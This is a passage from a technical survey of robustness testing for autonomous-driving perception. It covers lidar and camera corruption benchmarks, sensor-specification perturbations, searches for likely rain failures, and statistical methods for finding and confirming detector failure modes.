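| Fast-moving objects | 54.6 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
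| Motion compensation error | not tested | not tested | 11.0 | 27.6 |

The most damaging corruption here comes from errors in the car's estimated motion. The car moves while the lidar scans, so the software uses this estimate to bring all the points into one coordinate system. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to the estimate, CenterPoint lost 81% of its score. Removing some of the points did little harm, which they attribute to missing points being common in the training data.

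Weather affected the results on the two datasets very differently. Snow lowered PV-RCNN's score by 32 points and CenterPoint's by only 3, while fog lowered them by 5 and 15. Dong and colleagues think that detectors trained on nuScenes resist bad weather because the dataset contains some, such as rain. This might explain the rain and snow scores, but not CenterPoint's drop in fog. The two benchmarks also simulate snow with different programs, so some of the difference may come from the simulators.

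Recordings from real bad weather could settle this, and Dong and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently in their synthetic weather and in real bad weather. But the existing recordings, like the camera images from BDD100K, differ from the training data in more than the weather, because they were made in other cities with different vehicles and lidars. The agreement is a reason to use synthetic weather to compare detectors, but it doesn't show which simulated snowfall corresponds to a given storm.

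### Errors within the sensor's specification

Most of these severities are a researcher's choice. SORBET, a testing tool presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, takes its limits from lidar manuals and from measurements of how lidars record different surfaces. Pham, Yang and Yang, in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, found accuracies of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres in the specifications of three popular lidars and used the smallest. Each point may move by a vector δ with

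√(δx² + δy² + δz²) ≤ 2 cm

The recorded points already contain the real sensor's error, so the total error is somewhat larger than this, but the change is too small to see in a picture of the point cloud. SORBET also has perturbations for missing returns and for different surfaces:

| Perturbation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Range error | all points, or only those on labelled objects, move by up to 2 cm, in random directions or all in the same one |
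| Missing returns | one point in 10,000 disappears |
| Darker surface | 60% of each object's points disappear, roughly as if a white car were black |
| Brighter surface | each object gains 67% more points |
| Error that grows with distance | an object's points shift by 2.5 cm up to 30 m away, 4 cm up to 60 m and 8 cm beyond |

The team applied 15 versions of these perturbations to 3,769 KITTI point clouds and ran five detectors on the results, including one from Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The table shows the share of objects whose box moved by more than 10 centimetres along any axis, and the change in the number of objects detected. The range error here is Gaussian and applies to all points.

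| Detector | Range error: boxes moved | Range error: change in detections | Darker surface: boxes moved | Darker surface: change in detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 4.5% | 6.1% | 32.1% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 19.1% | 13.9% | 28.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 7.4% | 6.4% | 26.8% | 15.0% |
| TED | 1.6% | 3.0% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Apollo | 16.0% | 6.4% | 28.4% | 20.1% |

A car can usually tolerate a box that is 10 centimetres off, so the change in detections matters more. The largest change, 23.5%, comes from deleting 60% of an object's points, which is a large alteration. Errors of up to 2 centimetres changed detections by 3 to 14%, which is smaller but still a lot for noise that a working sensor can produce.

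Some of the results for uniform noise look odd. With the same 2-centimetre limit as the Gaussian noise, it moved no TED box by more than 10 centimetres and left TED's number of detections unchanged. For PointPillars, uniform noise changed the number of detections more than Gaussian noise did (9.6%). Pham and colleagues discuss why noise on the objects alone might have no effect, but this doesn't explain TED's result, because every point moved in that test. The uniform-noise tests need repeating before anyone relies on their results.

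According to the paper's abstract, removing just two points can noticeably reduce detection performance. The method removes one point in 10,000, which is 10 to 12 points from a full KITTI sweep. Detectors trained on KITTI usually use only the quarter of the sweep in front of the car, which would lose about three points, roughly matching the abstract's figure. PointRCNN and Apollo were affected most, with up to 12.5% of boxes moving by more than 10 centimetres and detections changing by up to 2.5%. Both add up the confidence of all the points in a region and compare the total with a threshold, so losing one point can put a borderline object below it. PointRCNN's output can also vary by up to seven objects between runs on identical input, so the team averaged five runs.

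Retraining on a mixture of one third original and two thirds perturbed data improved detection in perturbed data. For the darker surfaces, the three retrained detectors found 6.5 to 10.8% more objects in perturbed data, but 4.4 to 5.1% fewer in the original data.

### From a shifted box to a wrong prediction

The trajectory predictor also uses a detected car's box to estimate where that car will be in the next few seconds. KITTI's point clouds are not consecutive, so Pham and colleagues could not run a predictor on them. Instead, they measured the position errors of the detected boxes, added errors of the same size to vehicle paths from 150 nuScenes scenes, and gave the altered paths to the predictor Trajectron++. They did the same with Apollo's predictor in a simulator.

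The average effect was small, at most 0.16 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.3 metres for Apollo. A car 1.73 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.935 metres of space on each side, so errors of this size would rarely make it seem to change lanes.

The worst 1% of predictions were much further off. For Trajectron++, a sideways error of 6 centimetres in every third frame shifted the predicted path by 11 centimetres on average, but the same error in every frame shifted it by only 6. The occasional error had more effect because it looks like a swerve, while a constant one just moves the whole path. In Apollo, the constant error did more harm and moved the end of the predicted path by 1.14 metres, enough to cross the lane line. The Apollo test used a single scenario with two cars in parallel lanes, and Apollo's predictions varied a lot between runs. Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for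 no reason but kept to its planned path. Trajectron++'s largest error, 9.77 metres, occurred when the team replaced a vehicle's position in one frame with its position in the frame before.

A detector can also return the right boxes too late, and test rules that only check the boxes would miss this failure. If the lidar delivers ten sweeps per second, the software drops any sweep that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues made fewer than 670 changes to each point cloud to produce extra detections in Apollo and in Autoware, another driving system. Average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, and the share of dropped sweeps rose by 9%.

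### Searching for likely rain

Delecki and colleagues searched for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a lidar system fail, whereas the search methods for images looked for the worst case and ignored how likely it was. The lidar system combined the detector PointPillars with a tracker, which links boxes of the same vehicle over time, and a trajectory predictor.

In a first demonstration, each of the m points on one chosen car could disappear independently with probability θ = 0.1. The likelihood of a particular disturbance that removes n of them is

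p = θⁿ(1 − θ)^(m−n)

so every additional missing point makes it (1 − θ)/θ = 9 times less likely. The search found a failure that required removing only 15 points, all at the third time step. The detected heading turned by almost 180°, and the system predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction. An adversarial method that deletes the points most important to the detector removed 112 points across all the time steps. With 97 more missing points, that disturbance is about 10⁹³ times less likely under this formula. The exact factor means little, because real obstructions hide neighbouring points together, but the difference in the number of points is informative.

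For the main experiment, the program chose a rain rate and a random sample of raindrop effects at each time step. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning that tries out sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. The reward for each step was the log of its probability, so the rewards added up to the log probability of the whole sequence. A sequence that ended without a failure received a large penalty. A failure occurred if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position.

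| Test | Scenes with a failure, guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Rain of 20 to 40 mm/h | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Rain of 5 to 15 mm/h | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, prediction errors only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The 123 scenes came from nuScenes and had clear weather. Both methods had the same number of tries, but guided search took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so guided search may lose part of its advantage if both get equal time. The failed predictions from guided search were also more likely than those from random search. In one guided search failure, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started to drive straight ahead. The simulated rain made the vehicle appear to turn into the car's lane, which could cause needless hard braking.

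As with the worst-case searches, the 51.2% is not a failure rate, because the search had up to 2,000 tries per scene and did not add up the probabilities of all the failing sequences.

### When the second sensor helps

A fused detector combines lidar and camera data, so one sensor might compensate when the other fails, though this isn't guaranteed. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the fused detector Focals Conv lost 4 points when only the lidar was noisy, while PV-RCNN lost 19. But EPNet, another fused detector, fell from 82.7 to 60.9 under the same noise.

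In fog, rain and snow, which affect both sensors, the two fused KITTI detectors scored lower than PV-RCNN, which uses no camera images, but on nuScenes BEVFusion scored higher than CenterPoint in all three conditions. Fusion can also fail when only the lidar data is wrong. With the motion compensation error, the fused detector TransFusion's score fell from 66.4 to 9.0, below CenterPoint's 11.0.

How a detector combines camera and lidar data seems to affect its robustness. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five fused detectors on nuScenes with ten corruptions at three severities. The table shows the percentage of its score on clean data that each detector kept under corruption. The score combines mAP with errors in the position, size and heading of the boxes, among other errors.

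| Corruption | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing camera images | 97.4 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 84.2 |
| Random points removed | 92.5 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Whole beams removed | 78.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Fog | 80.6 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 58.3 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Sensors misaligned | 80.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
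| Average of all ten | 86.5 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 79.5 |

TransFusion relies little on its cameras but does worst when the lidar loses beams. It chooses where to look for objects from the point cloud alone, so the camera is unlikely to recover an object that the lidar missed. DeepInteraction mixes the data from both sensors early, which Beemelmanns and colleagues think lets errors from either one spread. SparseFusion first detects objects separately with each sensor. CMT, the most robust of the five, keeps the two kinds of data separate for longer and was also trained with one sensor randomly missing. The five detectors differ in many ways, so these explanations are plausible but unproven. Training the same detector with and without missing sensors would be a better test.

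Removing whole beams did more harm than removing random points, although it deleted less data at each of the three severities (50, 75 and 87.5% of the beams, compared with 70, 80 and 90% of the points). Random removal thins an object evenly and mostly preserves its shape, whereas removing beams can leave a distant pedestrian entirely between the remaining ones. A benchmark that only removes points at random would therefore underestimate the effect of a damaged or cheaper lidar.

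Two benchmarks give very different results for misalignment between camera and lidar. BEVFusion lost almost nothing in the test by Dong and colleagues (68.5 to 68.4 mAP), but 29.5% of its score in *MultiCorrupt*. Dong and colleagues added noise to the calibration that relates the two sensors, while *MultiCorrupt* rotated the data by 1 to 3° in 20 to 60% of cases. At 50 metres, a rotation of 1° moves a point by 0.87 metres and one of 3° by 2.6 metres. If the point cloud turned but the labels stayed in place, even a perfect lidar detector would lose accuracy. This would explain why TransFusion, which relies little on its cameras, lost 31.5% of its score.

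Newer fused detectors score higher under corruption, partly because they are more accurate on clean data. The lighter version of *DepthFusion* (2025) averaged 63.1 mAP on the corrupted nuScenes data, 6.7 points below its clean score. BEVFusion lost 7.4 points in the original benchmark. DepthFusion kept 90% of its clean score and BEVFusion kept 89%.

Researchers were still using the 27 corruptions in September 2026, when *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) applied them to compare camera-only, lidar-only and fused detectors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents a detector meant to handle corrupted data from the cameras, the lidar or both, without retraining for specific corruptions. The tests that corrupt data from both sensors are the most relevant to bad weather, because fog and snow usually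 affect both.

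## From failing inputs to failure modes

Turning thousands of failing inputs into a failure mode such as "the detector misses pedestrians who are partly hidden and backlit" takes five steps:

1. Remove near-duplicates.
2. Describe each failure, including the object, the kind of error and the scene.
3. Group similar failures.
4. State a condition that the failures in a group share.
5. Test the condition on fresh inputs and on matched controls, which lack the condition but are otherwise as similar as possible.

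Most of the research concerns steps 3 and 4. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as all backlit pedestrians. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model makes unusually many errors.

### Duplicates and descriptions

Many failing inputs are near-duplicates made from the same seed. Suppose a campaign yields 2,000 failing images, 20 from each of 100 street scenes. If the properties of two images from the same scene have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average the images are worth only about

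n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where n is the number of images and m the number per scene. With ρ = 0.5, this gives 2,000 / 10.5, or about 190. A simple remedy is to keep one failing input per object, for instance the one with the mildest perturbation.

The fuzzer has already recorded the perturbation, so the harder part is describing the scene, such as how far away the pedestrian was, how much of them was hidden, and where the light came from. The tester needs the same information for the objects the detector found in order to calculate a failure rate rather than just count failures.

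### Two conditions at once

In this invented example, a tester has recorded occlusion and backlight for 1,600 pedestrians. Each cell shows how many the detector missed.

| Pedestrians | Not backlit | Backlit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Partly hidden | 18 of 300 (6%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 63 of 400 (16%) |
| Total | 58 of 1,300 (4%) | 55 of 300 (18%) | 113 of 1,600 (7%) |

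The detector misses 45% of pedestrians who are both partly hidden and backlit. If the two effects simply added up, it would miss 7%, because occlusion alone adds 2 percentage points to a miss rate of 4% and backlight alone adds 1. A summary of one factor at a time doesn't show this interaction because it uses only the totals, in which occlusion appears to raise the miss rate from 4% to 16% and backlight from 4% to 18%. An engineer who relied on that summary might collect training images of partly hidden pedestrians in ordinary light, where the detector already finds 94% of them.

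The totals also depend on how often the two conditions occur together in the test set. If there were 400 partly hidden and backlit pedestrians instead of 100, still with a 45% miss rate, the total miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians would rise from 16% to 28% even though the detector had not changed. A fuzzer can shift these proportions a great deal because it controls which combinations appear in the test set.

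### Clustering heatmaps and image features

With only two recorded factors, a table is enough to group the failures. Often the tester doesn't know which factors matter, and clustering algorithms can group them without a list of candidate factors.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced HUDD, which groups failing images by which neurons contributed most to the wrong output. It starts from the network's output score and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share called its relevance:

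R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_j z_jk) · R_k

Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, and z_ik is how much neuron i in the layer below contributed to neuron k. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two lower neurons, it passes relevance of 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second.

The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap. HUDD calculates the distance between each pair of heatmaps, starts with each image in its own cluster, and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union varies least. It picks the number of clusters beyond which adding more hardly makes them tighter. After doing this for every layer, it keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common.

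For a network that classifies where a driver is looking, HUDD sorted 5,371 failing images into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images per cluster would cover 80 images, or 1.5% of the total. Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on five classifiers and one network that locates points on a face. They call one classifier "object detection", but it only decides whether a person is wearing glasses. They didn't test HUDD on a detector that draws boxes around road users.

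To check whether the failures in each cluster had a common cause, the team used simulated images of eyes and heads, for which they knew every setting. A cluster counted as explained if one of the settings they considered risky had at least 50% less variance within the cluster than among all the failures, and its average in the cluster was close to a value likely to cause errors. This held for 87% of the clusters for gaze direction, 88% for head position and 57% for closed eyes. The definition of "close" is generous, though. The risky gaze angles are the boundaries between classes, which are 45° apart, and an average within a quarter of that distance counts as close, so half of all possible angles would pass that part of the test.

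Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, ran a stricter test. They created failures with known causes, such as blur, noise and darkness, and compared 99 ways of clustering them. They measured the purity of a cluster C as

P_C = max_f (C_f / |C|)

where C_f is the number of its images with cause f. A cluster of 18 blurred images and 2 dark ones has a purity of 0.9. They considered a cause covered if at least one cluster consisted of 90% or more of its images.

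The best methods used a separate network, trained on everyday photographs, to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compressed the lists and searched for dense groups. They used no information from inside the tested network. One of these methods reached an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes. The median purity was 80% for methods that used such a separate network without further training, and 65% for those that used heatmaps or autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct images).

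Attaoui and colleagues think heatmaps do badly when the cause of a failure affects the whole image. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another on the eyes, the two can end up in different clusters even though blur caused both failures. This matters less in fuzz testing, where the tester already knows which images are blurred. But features from a separate network also have a drawback, since they group images that look alike even if the similarity doesn't affect the detector.

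Rare causes were harder to find. For causes behind less than 18% of the failing images, the coverage of the most reliable method fell from 100% to 85%, and that of one weaker method fell from 77% to 34%. No method did well when a cause accounted for less than 5%. A tester should therefore cluster the failures from each perturbation separately, so that a few dozen failures of one kind aren't lost among thousands of blurred images. These results come from four classifiers and two networks that output numbers, such as a steering angle, so whether they hold for box detectors is also untested. A natural adaptation would be to cluster image crops around the missed objects.

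Clusters of failures also leave out the inputs that the network handled correctly. Even if every image in a cluster shows a wet road, the detector may work well on other wet roads. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) therefore uses a simulator to generate many images for each cluster, some that cause failures and some that don't, and derives an expression for the simulator settings that lead to failure.

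### Rules over known scene parameters

When testers generate a scene themselves, they can record its parameters exactly. They can then fit a decision tree, which splits the tests by one parameter at a time, using the split that best separates failures from passes. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "IF more than 30% of the pedestrian is hidden AND the sun is within 20° of the camera's viewing direction, THEN the detector fails".

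A large tree is hard to read. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, use an algorithm called RuleFit, which grows many trees and turns each path into a variable that is 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear model to these variables and the original parameters, with a penalty that removes most of the terms. For the pedestrians in the table, an exact model of this kind would be

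miss rate = 4% + 2%·H + 1%·B + 38%·H·B

where H is 1 for partly hidden pedestrians and B is 1 for backlit ones. The last term represents the rule with both conditions, and its size makes the combination hard to overlook.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues use the rules to describe where an updated driving system behaves differently in a simulator from its previous version. Their rules concern the whole system's behaviour, so an engineer would still have to check whether perception caused the difference.

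Another tool for simulated tests, *VERIFAI* (2019), stores failures in an error table, with a row for each failing test and a column for each feature of the scene. For ordered features, such as distance, the tool can apply principal component analysis to find the combinations of features along which the failures vary most. For unordered features, such as car model, it lists the most common values.

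Common values among the failures can mislead, because the table contains no successful tests. Suppose 60% of the failures involve a white car. By Bayes' rule,

P(failure | white) = P(white | failure) · P(failure) / P(white)

Suppose the detector fails in 5% of all tests, and 60% of the failing tests have a white car. If 20% of all tests have a white car, the failure rate with white cars is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 15%, three times the average. But if 60% of all tests have a white car, the rate is 5%, the same as the average, and colour makes no difference.

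*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that VerifAI can also use the result of each test to guide the next ones. White cars may therefore dominate the table only because the search kept returning to them. The tester can avoid this bias by learning the rules from a separate random sample.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports using this method with VerifAI in a flight simulator to find and diagnose several kinds of failure, some of which were fixed by retraining. The rate at which the system met its specification rose from 55% to 86%, which the paper still describes as far too low for a safety-critical system.

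Rules can only contain parameters that somebody recorded. If nobody noted which pedestrians wore high-visibility clothing, no tree can split on it.

### Conditions in ordinary language

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can supply descriptions that nobody recorded. *HiBug2* (2025) uses GPT models to choose attributes and assign tags such as "dark" or "occluded", then searches for combinations of tags with many errors. The models sometimes assign wrong tags, but *HiBug2* argues that a few misplaced examples hardly change the average error of a slice. This is reasonable if the wrong tags are random, but less reassuring if the models have trouble with the same dark, cluttered images as the detector, because the wrong tags would then be concentrated among the failures.

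Tags also express relations poorly. "Bicycle", "person" and "occluded" don't show which of the two is hidden. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It also counts errors for each object separately, whereas HiBug2 calculates them for whole images.

### Why detectors need errors counted per object

A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, but a detector may find nine of the ten pedestrians in a street image. If the tester marks the whole image as wrong, the nine correct detections also count as failures, and the tester can no longer trace the error to the pedestrian the detector missed.

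With the miss rates from the table, the loss of information is easy to calculate. Assume that the detector misses each ordinary pedestrian independently with a probability of 4%, and each hidden and backlit one with a probability of 45%. An image with ten ordinary pedestrians contains at least one miss with probability

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%

If one of the ten objects is hidden and backlit, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.96⁹ × 0.55 = 62%. The condition multiplies the error rate per object by eleven but less than doubles the error rate per image. Counting per image would also make crowded images look like a separate failure mode, because they contain more objects to miss.

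Zhang and colleagues compared both ways of counting for the condition "faces partially hidden by objects". Of the ten highest-ranked examples, 80% were correct when the method analyzed single faces and 60% when it analyzed whole images.

### How GH-ESD generates and checks its conditions

GH-ESD gets its candidate conditions from two sources. A large language model lists situations likely to be difficult for the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further conditions.

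The vision-language model then receives each object's box and has to answer whether the condition applies. GH-ESD uses the model's internal scores z for the two possible answers to calculate how well condition h fits object u:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", c is 0.88. The method discards objects with c below 0.5, sorts the rest and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line to test whether errors become more frequent as c increases. It accepts the condition if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

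Taking the steepest slope from many windows makes it easier for a condition to pass by chance, especially if some windows contain few objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between c and the error, with p < 0.05. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test. Since the two perform about equally well, testers have little reason to prefer the slope.

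Requiring a trend can also exclude real failure modes. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the errors did not rise consistently with c, although distant objects are usually harder to detect. This may be because c measures the language model's confidence that a car counts as very distant rather than the distance itself. Where lidar or stereo data give the distance in metres, the tester should use that instead.

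### The GESD benchmark

Measuring whether a method finds the right slices requires knowing those slices beforehand. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from KITTI and 5,000 from COCO. They ran four detectors and a segmentation network on the images and collected the missed and false objects. Three researchers then defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning the objects to these slices.

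The main score, precision at 10, is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked objects for a slice that belong to that slice. The team adapted two older methods, FACTS and HiBug, for detectors.

| Score | GH-ESD | HiBug2 | HiBug | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Precision at 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

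When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, its precision at 5 rose to 0.77, almost equal to GH-ESD's, while its precision at 10 stayed at 0.63. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64).

GH-ESD also proposed far fewer conditions than HiBug2, returning 102 slices compared with 3,666 combinations of tags. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% matched one that the researchers had defined, and together these covered 90% of the defined slices. Of HiBug2's combinations, 36% matched, covering 71%. The language model that judged the matches had also written GH-ESD's conditions, so its judgments might have been biased towards their wording.

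For the benchmark, the team replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined slices. Every remaining error therefore belongs to a known slice, which makes the benchmark easier in this respect than a real test campaign, which also produces many errors with no pattern. The scores measure how well a method assigns objects to known slices, but not how often it would report a false failure mode among irregular errors.

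Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Conditions drawn from that knowledge alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for conditions drawn from the images. The method is therefore good at checking for familiar difficulties, but it might do worse at finding a weakness peculiar to one detector that nobody would guess from a description of the task.

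### Explanations from inside the model

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that a separate language model only guesses why another network failed. Their alternative requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first estimates named concepts and then chooses a class from these estimates alone. If the class is wrong, the engineer can change a concept's estimate and see whether the class changes.

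CB-SLICE scores the influence of concept i on a misclassified image as

T_i = (1 − c_i) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + c_i · D(y₁ ‖ y)

where c_i is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, y is its original prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are its predictions with the concept set to absent or present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two predictions differ.

Suppose a classifier mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist. It gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3 and the concept "riding posture" a probability of 0.8. Setting the concept to absent raises the probability of "pedestrian" to 0.9, and setting it to present lowers it to 0.2. These two predictions diverge from the original by 0.79 and 0.03, so T is 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 0.18. A concept that hardly changes the prediction has a T close to zero.

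CB-SLICE selects the most influential concepts for each class, clusters the misclassified images by the model's estimates of these concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. It ranks clusters higher if the model represents their images similarly and assigns them the same wrong class.

These explanations are directly linked to the model's decision, unlike GH-ESD's. But the method requires a layer of named concepts, which ordinary detectors lack, and Konforti and colleagues developed it for classifiers. A tester can use an explanation that doesn't describe the model's internals, as long as it predicts failures on new inputs. A correct account of those internals matters more to an engineer who wants to change the network.

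### Sorting failures from deployment logs

Language models can also group failures that occurred in operation, where nobody controlled the conditions. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) give a vision-language model frames from before and after each failure and ask for a likely cause. To save space, they keep a frame only if it differs enough from the last one they kept. A language model then sorts the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and combines the results into one list. It also flags failures that fit no category.

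The team compared the explanations with experts' explanations for robots doing kitchen tasks. Another language model judged that the two agreed in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones. The team also applied the method to dashcam videos of car crashes, for which it had no expert explanations. If the accuracy there is similar to that for real robots, about four in ten explanations will still be wrong after they are sorted.

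The method also reports how common each category is among the failures, which, as with the error table, is not a failure rate.

### How a plausible failure mode can be false

Clustering algorithms generally return clusters even when the failures have nothing in common. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that HUDD produces some "spurious clusters", whose images have no clear common cause. People can also find a theme in unrelated images. One way to check a cluster's proposed label is to mix the cluster's images with other failing images and ask someone who hasn't seen them to sort them using only the label. If they do no better than chance, the label doesn't describe the cluster.

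Searching through many conditions produces false discoveries even when the label is clear. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects regardless of conditions, and a tester examines 3,666 combinations of tags, such as "red car, wet road, evening", with 20 objects each. The probability of seven or more misses in any one combination is about 0.24%, so around nine combinations will show a miss rate of at least 35% by chance.

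The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this problem. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ (k / m) · q

and accepts the first k conditions. Under standard assumptions, at most a share q of the accepted conditions will be false on average. With 100 conditions and q = 5%, the smallest p-value passes on its own if it is at most 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues report that GH-ESD's results with the rank correlation stayed stable under this correction. Even a real failure mode usually looks worse in the data that revealed it than in new data, because the tester picked it for its high error rate.

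A label can also describe the images correctly without predicting errors. "Pedestrian near a parked van" may fit every image in a cluster, even though the detector finds most other pedestrians near parked vans. The tester can check for this by measuring the miss rate among all objects that fit the description, but must select them without knowing which ones the detector missed.

The fuzzer can create a failure mode. HUDD found a cluster of eye images with unlikely face positions, which Fahmy and colleagues attribute to their limited control over the simulator. Two clusters of head images showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. A badly pasted pedestrian can also create one. To find out whether occlusion or the pasting caused a miss, the tester can paste the same pedestrian into the same street with nothing in front of them. If the detector still misses the pedestrian,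 occlusion doesn't explain the miss.

### Confirming a failure mode

A tester can confirm the example of the hidden and backlit pedestrians as follows:

1. Define the condition in measurable terms before looking at new data. "Partly hidden" could mean that something covers 30 to 60% of the pedestrian, and "backlit" that the background is at least twice as bright as the person.
2. Collect fresh inputs from other drives. Splitting one recording into two sets is not enough, because neighbouring frames show the same person.
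3. Find matched controls. Each hidden and backlit pedestrian needs a counterpart who is hidden but not backlit, and another who is backlit but fully visible. All three should have a similar size in the image.
4. Run the detector and compare the miss rates.
5. Repeat the comparison on unedited recordings if the first one used edited images.

For two separate groups with miss rates p₁ and p₀ and sizes n₁ and n₀, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

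p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

If the numbers in the table came from fresh, independent pedestrians, the difference between backlit and other hidden pedestrians would be 39 percentage points, give or take 10.

Fuzzers allow better controls because they can produce two versions of the same scene. Suppose a tester takes 200 backlit, fully visible pedestrians and adds an object partly covering each one. The detector misses 70 pedestrians only in the version with the added object and 4 only in the version without it. The miss rate is therefore (70 − 4) / 200 = 33 percentage points higher with the object, with an interval of about 7 points on either side. Distance, clothing and background are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference, but the editing itself could. A second control, with the object pasted next to the pedestrian instead of in front, would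 help rule that out.

The miss rate may well be lower on unedited recordings than on the edited images, say 25% instead of 45%. If it is still clearly higher than for the controls, the failure mode is real, but the edits inflated the miss rate.

### What successful retraining proves

Many studies retrain the network on images from the failure mode and present the improvement as evidence that the engineers identified the cause of the failures. *HUDD* (2022), a paper on the software version of the method, adds that such retraining helps engineers comply with safety rules by letting them show that they took measures to improve safety. Better accuracy is useful whatever the reason for it, but it is weak evidence that the engineers found the cause, since extra training images often improve accuracy anyway.

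In HUDD's evaluation, retraining on images chosen with the help of the clusters raised the head-position network's accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%. Retraining on randomly chosen images, with the same number to label, raised it to 66.3%, so about 22 of the 24 percentage points did not depend on the clusters. Across all six networks, HUDD's advantage over the better of two such baselines was 0.3 to 2.1 points.

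Zhang and colleagues report a larger advantage for GH-ESD. They retrained Faster R-CNN on COCO images with bicycles, grouped the objects using the condition "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and gave more weight to groups on which the detector did badly. The AP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on the same images. However, the weighted version used a learning rate five times as high, which could account for part of the gain. The weights probably changed too slowly during training to matter. With the published settings and about 2,000 training steps, a group whose loss stayed 1 point above another's would have gained only about 2% in relative weight. The grouping may still have helped, since it gives small groups as much initial weight as large ones. The published score also covers all bicycles, so it doesn't show whether the detector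 improved most on those behind a person.

A better experiment would retrain two copies of the detector with identical settings, one on images that meet the condition and one on the same number of matched images that don't. If the miss rate for hidden and backlit pedestrians fell from 45% to 15% in the first copy but only to 40% in the second, the engineers would have good evidence that the detector had seen too few such pedestrians in training.

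Failed retraining doesn't disprove a failure mode either. If the backlight leaves a pedestrian's pixels as dark as the van behind them, or a lidar returns only two points from the person, training can't restore the missing information. The car then needs another sensor or has to drive more slowly.

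## Perturbations while the car is driving

An engineer can't work out how often a car would hit hidden, backlit pedestrians just from knowing that its detector misses 45% of them. Driving software receives several sensor readings per second and remembers recent detections, so a single miss often has no effect. But a few badly timed errors can cause a collision, even if they barely change an average over thousands of frames. Closed-loop tests can find such cases, and most testers run them in a simulator, where a collision does no damage.

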